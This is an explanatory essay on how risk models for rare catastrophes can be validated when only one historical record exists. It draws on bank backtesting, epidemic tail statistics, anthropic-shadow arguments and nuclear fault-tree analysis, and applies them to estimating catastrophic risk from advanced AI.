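# Validating risk models for phenomena with a single historical trajectory

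## What validation means when the outcome has barely happened

A risk model is an explicit method for turning assumptions and data into an estimate of how likely or how severe a harm is. Insurers use risk models to price flood cover, and banks use them to decide how much capital to hold against losses. More recently, researchers have begun to build them for catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a biological attack that an AI system helped someone carry out. The standard way to validate a risk model is to compare its estimates with what then happened. An insurer can do this with flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of the field that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this as a dilemma, because nobody can show that a risk model is valid without observing the same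 outcomes the model is meant to help prevent.

The workshop did not resolve this, but someone will have to judge such estimates because regulators already ask for them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risk, but it does not define those methods.

Validation here means gathering evidence on whether a model is reliable enough for a stated use. This is hard when there is only a single trajectory, a history that has run once and can't be rerun. A casino can count a roulette wheel's results for a month, but nobody can replay the industrial era a thousand times to count how often it ends in a given amount of warming, or replay the development of AI to count the disasters. Catastrophes also sit in the tail of the distribution, where outcomes are rare and extreme, so even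 a long history may contain few of them. In *Algorithm for Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues single out as an acute problem events of a size not yet seen in the historical record, whether earthquakes, industrial explosions or financial crashes.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as both laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. An AI system's score on a hacking test is one input. The risk model also needs estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. The whole model needs validating, because it can be poor even when the hacking test is excellent.

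### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of checking

Some uncertainty is chance variation. An insurer with good data knows roughly how many houses in a city will burn next year but not which ones, and more data will not change that. Other uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from a lack of knowledge. The same insurer may not know how often a new type of home battery catches fire, and more data would help. Touzet and colleagues place AI risk largely in the epistemic category. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to a system's weights, the numbers that training produces. Even developers have no blueprint of the system's internal logic, because they used an optimization process to fit it to data instead of designing it part by part.

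With many repetitions, we can separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, because chance averages out and ignorance leaves a persistent gap between the estimated risk and the observed frequency. On a single trajectory, the two are hard to separate. Ten quiet years may mean that the risk was low, or that it was high and people were lucky, and a short record has little statistical power to distinguish these explanations.

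Another problem is model error, the possibility that the model's structure or reasoning is wrong, as distinct from uncertainty about the numbers in it. Suppose an attack needs two steps and an AI system has a 10 percent chance of enabling each. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent. If any system that can do one can also do the other, it is 10 percent. An analyst could put wide error bars on both inputs and still miss this, because the mistake is in multiplying them as if they were independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

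Sornette and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking whether the computer code correctly solves the model's equations, and "validation" to mean checking whether the model agrees with the world. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can do verification with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck. For the two-step attack, verification would confirm that the program multiplied 0.1 by 0.1 and got 0.01. It would not show whether either 0.1 was correct or whether multiplying them was the right calculation.

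### The three parts of validation in bank supervision

US bank regulators give a short official account of the second activity in SR 26-2, guidance issued on April 17, 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance replaces SR 11-7, in force since April 2011, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is advisory, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

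The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. For a model that predicts mortgage defaults, a review of *conceptual soundness* examines the design, including the assumptions, the choice of data, the judgment calls, and the tests the developers ran. *Outcomes analysis* compares predicted defaults with actual ones, often through a backtest, which checks a model's past predictions against what then happened. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether new loan products, different customers or a changed market have made the model worse since it went into use.

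SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that act on their own over many steps) because they are novel and changing fast. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of such systems, meant to supplement existing practice on model risk. The exclusion covers AI systems that a bank uses as models. A risk model *about* AI is usually an ordinary quantitative one, built as a chain of probabilities or a network of causes, and an analyst can still apply the three-part scheme to it by analogy. The distinction between using AI as a model and modeling the risks of AI is harder to draw when analysts get their probabilities by asking language models to play the part of experts, as some now do.

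When there are no outcomes, almost no outcomes analysis is possible, and monitoring is weaker too. Monitoring can still detect that an input has changed or an assumption has expired, which is why assumption tracking is useful, but it cannot detect that the estimates have drifted away from the truth. The evaluation of conceptual soundness is affected least, though its reliability depends on how good the underlying theory is. Where theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing a model with other models. This is of limited help because models that share an assumption will agree whether or not the assumption is true. Sornette and colleagues hold that comparing codes without observations is not enough for validation.

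SR 26-2 notes that when a model relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment. Models of AI catastrophe rely on experts because outcome data are missing, so this check is unavailable where it is most needed. Partial validation recovers some of it by testing components of a model against the available evidence.

### Valid for which use?

An older and more radical worry is that validation is impossible even with plenty of data. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, made this case using models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which supported plans to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They argued that natural systems are open, meaning that the inputs are never completely known and something outside the model can always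 intervene. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel, so a faulty model may fit the data well. Concluding that a model is true because it fits well is a fallacy, like concluding that it is raining because someone who stays home on rainy days is at home.

Oreskes and colleagues supported their logical argument with evidence from groundwater models. Hydrologists had checked the forecasts of models that once matched the historical record, and in a review of five such studies, no model had predicted the future accurately. Sometimes the modelers had misunderstood the system, and sometimes the system changed in a way they had not foreseen. In several cases they had tuned the model to a short stretch of data that did not cover the range of natural conditions. Five studies is a small sample, but the last problem is an obvious risk in any field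 with a short record. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model only partially and by degrees, and that models are most useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas.

Sornette and colleagues accept the logic and find it less alarming. Statisticians have always known that a test can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it, and can never prove it, and they get on with their work. Trust in a model can still grow as it survives more tests. They write this as

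V′ / V = F(p, q; c)

where V is trust before a test and V′ trust after it. The multiplier F is above 1 if the test went well and below 1 if it went badly. It depends on p, a grade for how well the model matched the observations, on q, the corresponding likelihood for all rival explanations, and on c, which measures how far the test probed something new. Trust after many tests is the product of all the multipliers. The weak point is c. Sornette and colleagues concede that experts must set it largely by judgment, and that the basic difficulty is to say how relevant a test is when its conditions do not overlap with those of the decision. For catastrophes this is the normal situation. A hundred successful tests on small incidents may add up to little if nobody knows what small incidents reveal about large ones.

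In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposes testing a claim about a model's use, because modelers usually know from the start that the model is false in places, having simplified it on purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the target, so very accurate equations can be inadequate for explaining something to people who cannot follow them.

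Parker's main example is a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, built to screen and rank water policies up to the end of the century. Its builders could not test it directly, by trying it in the kind of use that matters, just as one cannot directly test a model of how radiation would spread after a reactor breach. They tested it indirectly by checking whether simulations of past years put lake levels on the correct side of the point where serious damage begins, and whether changes to the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. They also needed the model to run fast enough to try many policies. They judged it adequate, though Parker observes that they never explained why passing these particular tests was enough.

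Climate scientists have made the same kind of judgment about whole groups of models. Some models in CMIP6, a recent round of an international model comparison project, pointed to considerably more warming than decades of earlier research had. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* reports that scientists gave some models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

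For AI, the most important distinction is between ranking safeguards and setting a risk threshold, a level of risk above which a developer must not proceed. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1 percent, and at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 percent with safeguard A, B or C in place, but every figure is ten times too high. The ranking is still right, so a developer who can afford only one safeguard chooses correctly. But a regulator with a limit of 0.1 percent would forbid the system even with safeguard A, when the true figure is 0.02 percent. If the figures were ten times too low, the regulator could approve a system whose risk is above the limit.

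Ranking is safer only when the error is common to all the options. If the model leaves out a route to catastrophe that only safeguard C blocks, C may rank last even if it is the best choice. Such omissions are likely. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help set priorities, but it is a poor basis for a safety threshold, which requires an upper bound.

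Tying a model's validity to its use is risky because someone has to choose the use. The Yucca Mountain analysts asked only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal rules, and Oreskes and colleagues objected that this takes the adequacy of the rules for granted. Parker suggests that evaluators who cannot tell whether a model is fit for a demanding purpose consider an easier one, such as showing that an outcome is possible. This seems right, provided people then use the model only for the easier purpose. If a tool meant only for ranking also outputs probabilities, someone will be tempted to take them literally.

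### How the evidence differs between fields

Finance, climate science and pandemic preparedness all deal with single trajectories, but they do not all lack the same things.

| | Finance | Climate | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant events | Many trading days, few crises | One Earth, warming once under industrial emissions | A few a century | Incidents, poorly documented near misses, no catastrophe |
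| Stability of the underlying process | Low: products, rules and traders change | High for the physics, though conditions are leaving the observed range | Mixed: contagion works as before, while pathogens, travel and medicine differ | Very low: capabilities and defenses change within months |
| Available theory | Useful for ordinary markets, weak for panics | Strong: mechanics, thermodynamics, fluid dynamics | Good on spread, weak on how outbreaks start and how people behave | Weak: no first-principles account of how systems behave |
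| Do people react to the forecast? | Yes, often at once | Slowly, through emissions; the atmosphere does not react | Yes, within weeks | Yes: developers, attackers and defenders all adapt |

The number of observations alone doesn't determine how well a model can be validated. A bank can test a model on thousands of ordinary days and learn little about the losses that could ruin it. Climate science has only one planet to observe, but it is stronger on conceptual soundness because energy will still be conserved in a warmer world. AI risk analysis has neither a record of the relevant events nor a theory that could stand in for one. To estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success or reach from using AI, an analyst also needs to know how attackers fare without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become harder to observe as AI spreads into ordinary operations.

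The last row of the table affects what an outcome can prove even when one arrives. An epidemic forecast may look wrong because it frightened people into staying home. Similarly, if a risk model led an AI developer to delay a release and no disaster followed, that result would fit a correct warning and a false alarm equally well. Climate modelers handle this problem by making projections conditional on a path of emissions, so that a change of policy does not count against the physics. To tell a correct warning from a false alarm, the AI risk modelers would have to have written down beforehand what they expected to happen with the delay and without it, and only the forecast with the delay could be checked against an outcome.

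## Working out what the historical record can test

A forecast written down in advance is worth checking only if the record could contradict it. An analyst can calculate beforehand the chance that the record would expose a dangerous error in the model, using the rate of harm the model claims, a possible true rate that would make that claim dangerously wrong, and the length of the record. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. When the power is low, passing the test is very weak evidence for the model.

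### A year of trading days

Banks have the easiest version of this problem because they can forecast their trading losses every day and see the outcome the next. Their standard measure is value at risk. *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) traces it to a question from Dennis Weatherstone, then chairman of JP Morgan: "how much can we lose on our trading portfolio by tomorrow's close?" The answer needs a probability because a bank could in principle lose everything tomorrow. If the one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99 percent level, the bank should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Value at risk doesn't measure how much more than $10 million the bank loses on such a day, which is called an exception.

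The usual test of whether the number of exceptions fits the claimed rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. For T days, x exceptions and a claimed exception rate p, the test statistic is

LR = −2 ln { [(1 − p)^(T−x) · p^x] / [(1 − x/T)^(T−x) · (x/T)^x] }

The numerator is the probability of the record if the claimed rate is right, and the denominator is its probability if the true rate equals the observed frequency, the rate that fits the record best. LR is zero when the claimed rate equals the observed frequency and grows as the two move apart. For an accurate model, LR should exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so an analyst who accepts that rate of false alarms rejects any model with an LR above 3.84.

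Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a 99 percent model should have two or three exceptions. It passes the test with five exceptions (LR = 1.96) or six (3.56) but fails with seven (5.50). It also fails with none, for being too cautious. A model whose true exception rate is 2 percent, twice what it claims, has between one and six exceptions in about 76 percent of years, so the test will usually miss an error of this size.

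The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, has used a simpler count since its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Up to four exceptions in 250 days put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber, and ten or more in the red. A multiplier in the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red. The probabilities behind these boundaries, set out in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, give the following chances of landing in each zone.

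| True exception rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the claimed rate stays in the green zone about 44 percent of the time. The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single cutoff keeps the risks of rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones both low, so it includes an amber zone in which the supervisor asks for more information before acting. Because fee income can hide a bad risk model, banks compare the forecast both with their actual result and with the result they would have had if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the larger number of exceptions determines the zone.

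More data would help. With 1,000 trading days, a cutoff that rejects about 5 percent of accurate models accepts only about 15 percent of models with a 2 percent exception rate. But this calculation assumes that the days are independent and that the bank, its portfolio and the market stay much the same for four years.

Passing a test at one confidence level also validates a model only at that level. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested a popular method on about 1,000 daily prices for each of 30 large US stocks. The method assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This assumption did little harm at the 95 percent level, but the method underestimated risk further into the tail. It had a good reputation because people had chosen to use it at the 95 percent level. Similarly, the economist Jon Danielsson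 says in *Blame the models* (2008) that such models are useful for frequent small events but not for systemically important ones.

### When nothing has happened

Catastrophes leave far fewer outcomes to count, often none. Suppose an event has the same chance r of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without the event is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives rn ≈ 3, so after n years without the event, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no events in n years would be less than 5 percent.

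After 20 quiet years the bound is about 15 percent a year. A model that claims an annual risk of 0.1 percent fits comfortably under it, but so does one that claims 1 percent. To compare the two, we can divide the probability of the record under one by its probability under the other:

(0.999 / 0.99)^20 ≈ 1.2

The quiet years are only 1.2 times as likely under the lower-risk model as under the higher-risk one. Someone who began by thinking the two models equally likely should now give the lower-risk model a probability of about 55 percent.

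| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on annual risk | Odds favoring 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 254 | 1.2% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 8,500 to 1 |

It takes about 254 years without an event to favor an annual risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by 10 to 1, which is still modest evidence. A 20-year backtest could therefore have achieved little. If the true risk is 1 percent a year, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 years pass without an event, in which case the backtest would not contradict a model that claimed 0.1 percent. A single event in those 20 years would favor the higher rate by about 8.4 to 1. That is stronger evidence than a century without an event would provide, but a validator would want to assess the model before a catastrophe happens.

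Banks face a mild form of this problem with loans to borrowers who almost never default. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) guidelines cover the validation of these "low-default portfolios" separately.

However, a long enough record without an event can be strong evidence that the risk of it is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the same reasoning to the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 makes that survival about ten times less likely than a negligible risk does. A risk of 1 in 14,000 makes it about a million times less likely. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the first of these bounds falls to 1 in 870,000. The bounds hold only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they don't cover risks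 that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war.

### Extrapolating from the largest events

Some phenomena have also produced smaller disasters, whose sizes provide information that a count of catastrophes leaves out. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest observations to estimate how likely even larger ones are. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build sea defenses.

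There are two standard ways to select the data. With block maxima, an analyst divides the record into equal periods, such as years, and keeps the largest event in each. If the periods are long enough, the maxima approximately follow a known family of distributions, much as averages tend toward the bell curve. With threshold exceedances, the analyst keeps every event above a high threshold u. The amount y by which an event X exceeds the threshold then approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

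P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and ξ, the shape parameter, controls how quickly the probability falls as events get larger. If ξ is negative, sizes have an upper limit. If it is zero, the tail falls exponentially. If it is positive, the tail follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite, so the average size of past events never converges, however many there are. A high threshold leaves few events to fit, but a low one lets in ordinary events to which the theory may not apply.

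Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which left about 25 epidemics, and estimated ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. With that shape, an epidemic ten times as deadly as another very large one is only about four times as rare. A ξ above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible here because an epidemic's death toll can't exceed the population. They therefore transformed the data to remove the population limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. For epidemics above the threshold, this gave an expected toll of 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

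The historical death tolls are rough, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit on 10,000 copies of the data with each figure randomly altered by up to 20 percent, and on 10,000 more with one to seven epidemics missing. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1. This gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on inaccurate or missing records, but it doesn't test whether a power law is the right curve.

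Corral (2020) disputes this point in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, also fits all 72 epidemics well, and its mean is finite. One of Cirillo and Taleb's main pieces of evidence was that the largest epidemic's share of all deaths did not shrink toward zero as events accumulated, although it eventually must if the mean is finite. The Black Death alone accounts for almost 40 percent of the deaths in their data. Corral simulated 72 events from the log-normal distribution and the share behaved in much the same way, because it can take far more than 72 events to approach zero even when the mean is finite.

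Corral's statistical test found the power law adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Even for these, the estimated exponent kept changing as the threshold rose, as expected if the true distribution were log-normal. The log-normal is also heavy-tailed, so Cirillo and Taleb's warning against treating epidemics like car accidents, whose yearly toll varies little, still holds. The record of 72 epidemics is enough to show that this treatment is mistaken, but not to determine how fast the tail falls beyond the Black Death.

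Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a shorter period with more events, 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They knew the death toll and duration of 182. They measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and estimated ξ at 1.40. They left out everything after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had begun to end epidemics early, so their distribution describes epidemics that medicine does little to stop.

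Their main innovation was to hold the distribution of intensities fixed while letting the number of epidemics per year vary. Under this model, the average recurrence time of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years around 1918 and is 400 years today, with a 95 percent interval of 332 to 489. A conventional fit with a constant rate gives 235 years, well outside that interval. The interval accounts for possible errors of up to 50 percent in the recorded intensities but not for model error, which makes the larger difference here.

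Marani and colleagues' best-known figure, a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year life, also depends on the easily missed assumption that the pandemic is eight times as intense as COVID-19 had been. They reasoned that lockdowns and other measures had prevented most of the deaths. For the intensity they recorded, they give a recurrence time of 59 years, which implies a lifetime chance of about 82 percent.

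The conference version by Marani and colleagues went further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment arrived within a year. Such a pandemic would need an intensity nearly 90 times the highest in their data. No recorded epidemic can test the curve at that intensity, and Corral's objection becomes stronger the further the curve is extrapolated.

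### When the process changes

All these calculations assume that the past and the future come from the same process, or at least that the analyst knows how that process is changing. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's funds by citing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such moves would be if losses followed a bell curve. A loss five standard deviations from the mean should occur about once in 14,000 years, and one 25 standard deviations from the mean about once in 10^135 years.

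A wrong model explains the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management much better than the "10 sigma" event that two of its partners blamed. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument with Bayes' rule. Suppose an investor initially put the odds at a million to one in favor of the bell curve over a rival model. The bell curve gives such a loss a chance of about 8 in 10^24, and the rival gives it a chance of one in a million. After one such loss, the odds are more than 100 billion to one against the bell curve.

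Fatter tails are only part of the answer. A standard deviation is estimated from past data, and if the past was calm, the estimate will be too small. If typical price movements grow tenfold, a move that was 25 standard deviations becomes 2.5, which even a bell curve produces about once in 160 days. The economist Kay describes banks that estimated the risk of betting against the Swiss franc partly with data from when its value was pegged. Those data were calm because of the peg, and they contained no information about what would happen when it ended.

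Danielsson (2024), in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, argues that banks change their behavior in every financial crisis. They pursue profits on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day, according to the summary on VoxEU, they try to survive, selling what they would normally hold. A model built from the 999 normal days then no longer describes how they behave. Danielsson quotes a senior decision maker from the 2008 crisis: "We used the models until we didn't".

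Collecting a longer record does not solve this. Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures*, summarizing work by Danielsson and Zhou, reports that risk estimates would need half a century of daily data to reach their theoretical accuracy, and no financial market stays the same for that long. Some analysts instead extrapolate from daily stock prices to a crisis that should occur once in 43 years. An article from Informa Connect objects that this only works if the process is stable and the tail has the assumed shape far beyond the data, and that nobody can verify either condition.

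Danielsson uses the word "riskometer" to mock the belief that financial risk can be read off an instrument. Naked Capitalism's *The myth of the riskometer* (2009) notes that his criticism undermines the usual debate over whether to trust models or judgment, because if nobody can measure risk precisely, judgment is in doubt too. Unlike a thermometer, which doesn't affect the weather, a risk model changes the market it describes when traders act on it. Bank Underground's *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020) suggests that widespread reliance on similar models made investors sell together in past crashes. Danielsson's *Perceived and actual risk* (2022) argues that the risk measured by models is negatively correlated with the underlying risk. If so, good backtests during a boom may be a bad sign.

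This criticism is strongest against estimates of crisis probabilities. Value at risk still has some use for managing ordinary losses, because they happen often enough for a bank to notice when the model stops working.

### Do survivors see too few catastrophes?

The historical record may also be biased because nobody could observe a past in which humanity had gone extinct. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we therefore underestimate the risk of events that could have prevented our existence, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

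In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance P of occurring in some period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. Given that we are here, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times larger, and Ćirković and colleagues treat that factor as a measure of our overconfidence. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so they conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

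Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. If we already knew that P was 0.5, we should indeed expect survivors to have seen few eruptions. But we don't know P. We start from the record and want to infer it, and our survival is itself evidence that P is low. The two effects cancel. For a history with n periods and k eruptions, all of them survived, the probability is proportional to

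P^k · (1 − P)^(n−k) · Q^k

The factor for survival, Q^k, does not contain P, so it cancels in any comparison between values of P. If survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, the proposed correction would turn this frequency of 1/11 into a chance of 1/2. But the record is about 72 times as likely if P is 1/11 as it is if P is 1/2, whatever the value of Q.

Thomas argues that survivors can estimate the eruption rate from the observed frequency in the ordinary way, even though they could not have seen anything else. The argument compares them with a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian would estimate the rate from the observed frequency. An Earthling with the same facts differs only in knowing which of the two observers they are, and that has no bearing on volcanoes. The argument assumes that known chances should guide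 our expectations as usual, even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Thomas expects this assumption to be controversial.

The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because a long quiet record keeps most of its value as evidence on either view. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected their extinction bounds for this bias by treating the existence of observers as given. If humans became capable of studying their past through a single chance step, the correction changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. It was severe only if that capability took a nearly fixed time to develop, almost as long as the whole record, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake, because surviving long enough to become an observer is also evidence of a low extinction rate.

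### A few years of AI deployment

For advanced AI, the quiet record is too short for this dispute to matter much. Chatbots have been in wide public use for about four years without a catastrophe. If we assume the annual risk stayed constant, those years favor a risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by just 1.04 to 1. They count against an annual risk of 50 percent, which would have given only about a 6 percent chance of four quiet years. They do not rule out an annual risk of 10 percent, which would have given a 66 percent chance. We would need about 3,000 quiet years to put the annual risk below 0.1 percent at the 95 percent level.

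The process has also changed over time. If developers replace a system after six months without a catastrophe, that system's record rules out only a rate above six catastrophes a year. Pooling the records of successive systems would help if each new system were at least as safe as the one before, but later systems are more capable and may be more dangerous. In that case, the bound applies to the average risk over the whole period, and the current risk could be much higher. If the risk doubles with each new system, every six months, most of the accumulated risk comes from recent systems, and the 95 percent bound on the current rate never falls below three catastrophes a year, however long the record without a catastrophe becomes. Nobody knows whether risk grows this way, but the absence of catastrophes so far could not rule it out.

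Counting uses instead of years gives larger numbers but doesn't solve the problem. A billion uses without a catastrophe give an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion uses, which still allows for three in the next billion. Whatever the unit, the bound for a future period as long as the past one is about three events. Uses are also far from interchangeable, since a million requests for recipes are no evidence of how a system would respond to a skilled attacker. The large count is useful for harms common enough to have appeared in it, because an analyst can compare their predicted and observed rates.

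## Testing the parts of a model and learning from precursors

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely one is. But most catastrophes require several things to go wrong, and each happens more often than the catastrophe itself. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. A manufacturer can't fly an aircraft for that long before selling it, but it can test a pump or a flight computer thousands of times and calculate what the results imply for the whole aircraft.

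Tests of the parts can show that each estimate is about right, but not that the model combines them correctly or includes every part that matters. The nuclear industry has long experience with both problems.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Analysts often use fault trees to estimate the probabilities at an event tree's branches.

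Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start and run the cooling pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core. Each generator fails one time in ten, and the steam-driven pump fails one time in 20. The yearly probability of core damage by this path is

0.05 × (0.1 × 0.1) × 0.05 = 0.000025

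or once in 40,000 years. Nobody can check that figure directly. But if operators start each generator once a month, they will have 120 test starts after five years, and about 12 of them should have failed.

The part in brackets comes from a fault tree. Both generators must fail, so the tree joins them with an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone. If the causes are independent, the formulas are

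AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose both generators draw on the same fuel tank, and the fuel has a 1 percent chance of being bad. The backup supply now fails if both generators fail independently or if the fuel is bad, so its failure probability rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and the risk of core damage doubles. The monthly tests would barely show the problem, because each generator's failure rate would rise only from 10 percent to 10.9 percent.

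### The nuclear record

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

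The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimate. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC stopped treating the overall estimate as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The accident supported the study's finding that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. It gave less support to the study's estimate that the chance of a melted core was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years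 in total, so at that rate the chance of a melted core by then was at most a few percent.

Much the same sequence had begun 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same type of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. That event was a precursor, meaning that it completed part of the path to a catastrophe without reaching it. The Lewis group had recommended analyzing such events with the study's methods, and in 1979 the NRC set up a program to do so.

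The worldwide record now allows a rough check of the 1975 figure. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The events are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima, which can be counted as one event or three.

| Events counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
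|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.02% |

The observed rate is between four and ten times the predicted one. The last column treats each event as independent, which is wrong for Fukushima because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Counting them once is better for testing how often accidents start, though three melted cores do more harm than one. Chernobyl could arguably be left out, since its Soviet design was quite unlike the American reactors in the study. With both changes, two events remain. If the 1975 figure were right, the chance of at least two in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 17 percent, so the record is no longer strong evidence against it.

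Counting a different kind of event gives a much larger gap. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* uses a database of 99 incidents, compiled from archives and news reports, that includes fires and steam leaks as well as meltdowns. It concludes that safety analyses underestimate the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's method dramatically underestimates accident risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish a historical database of the events it rates, so researchers have to build their own.

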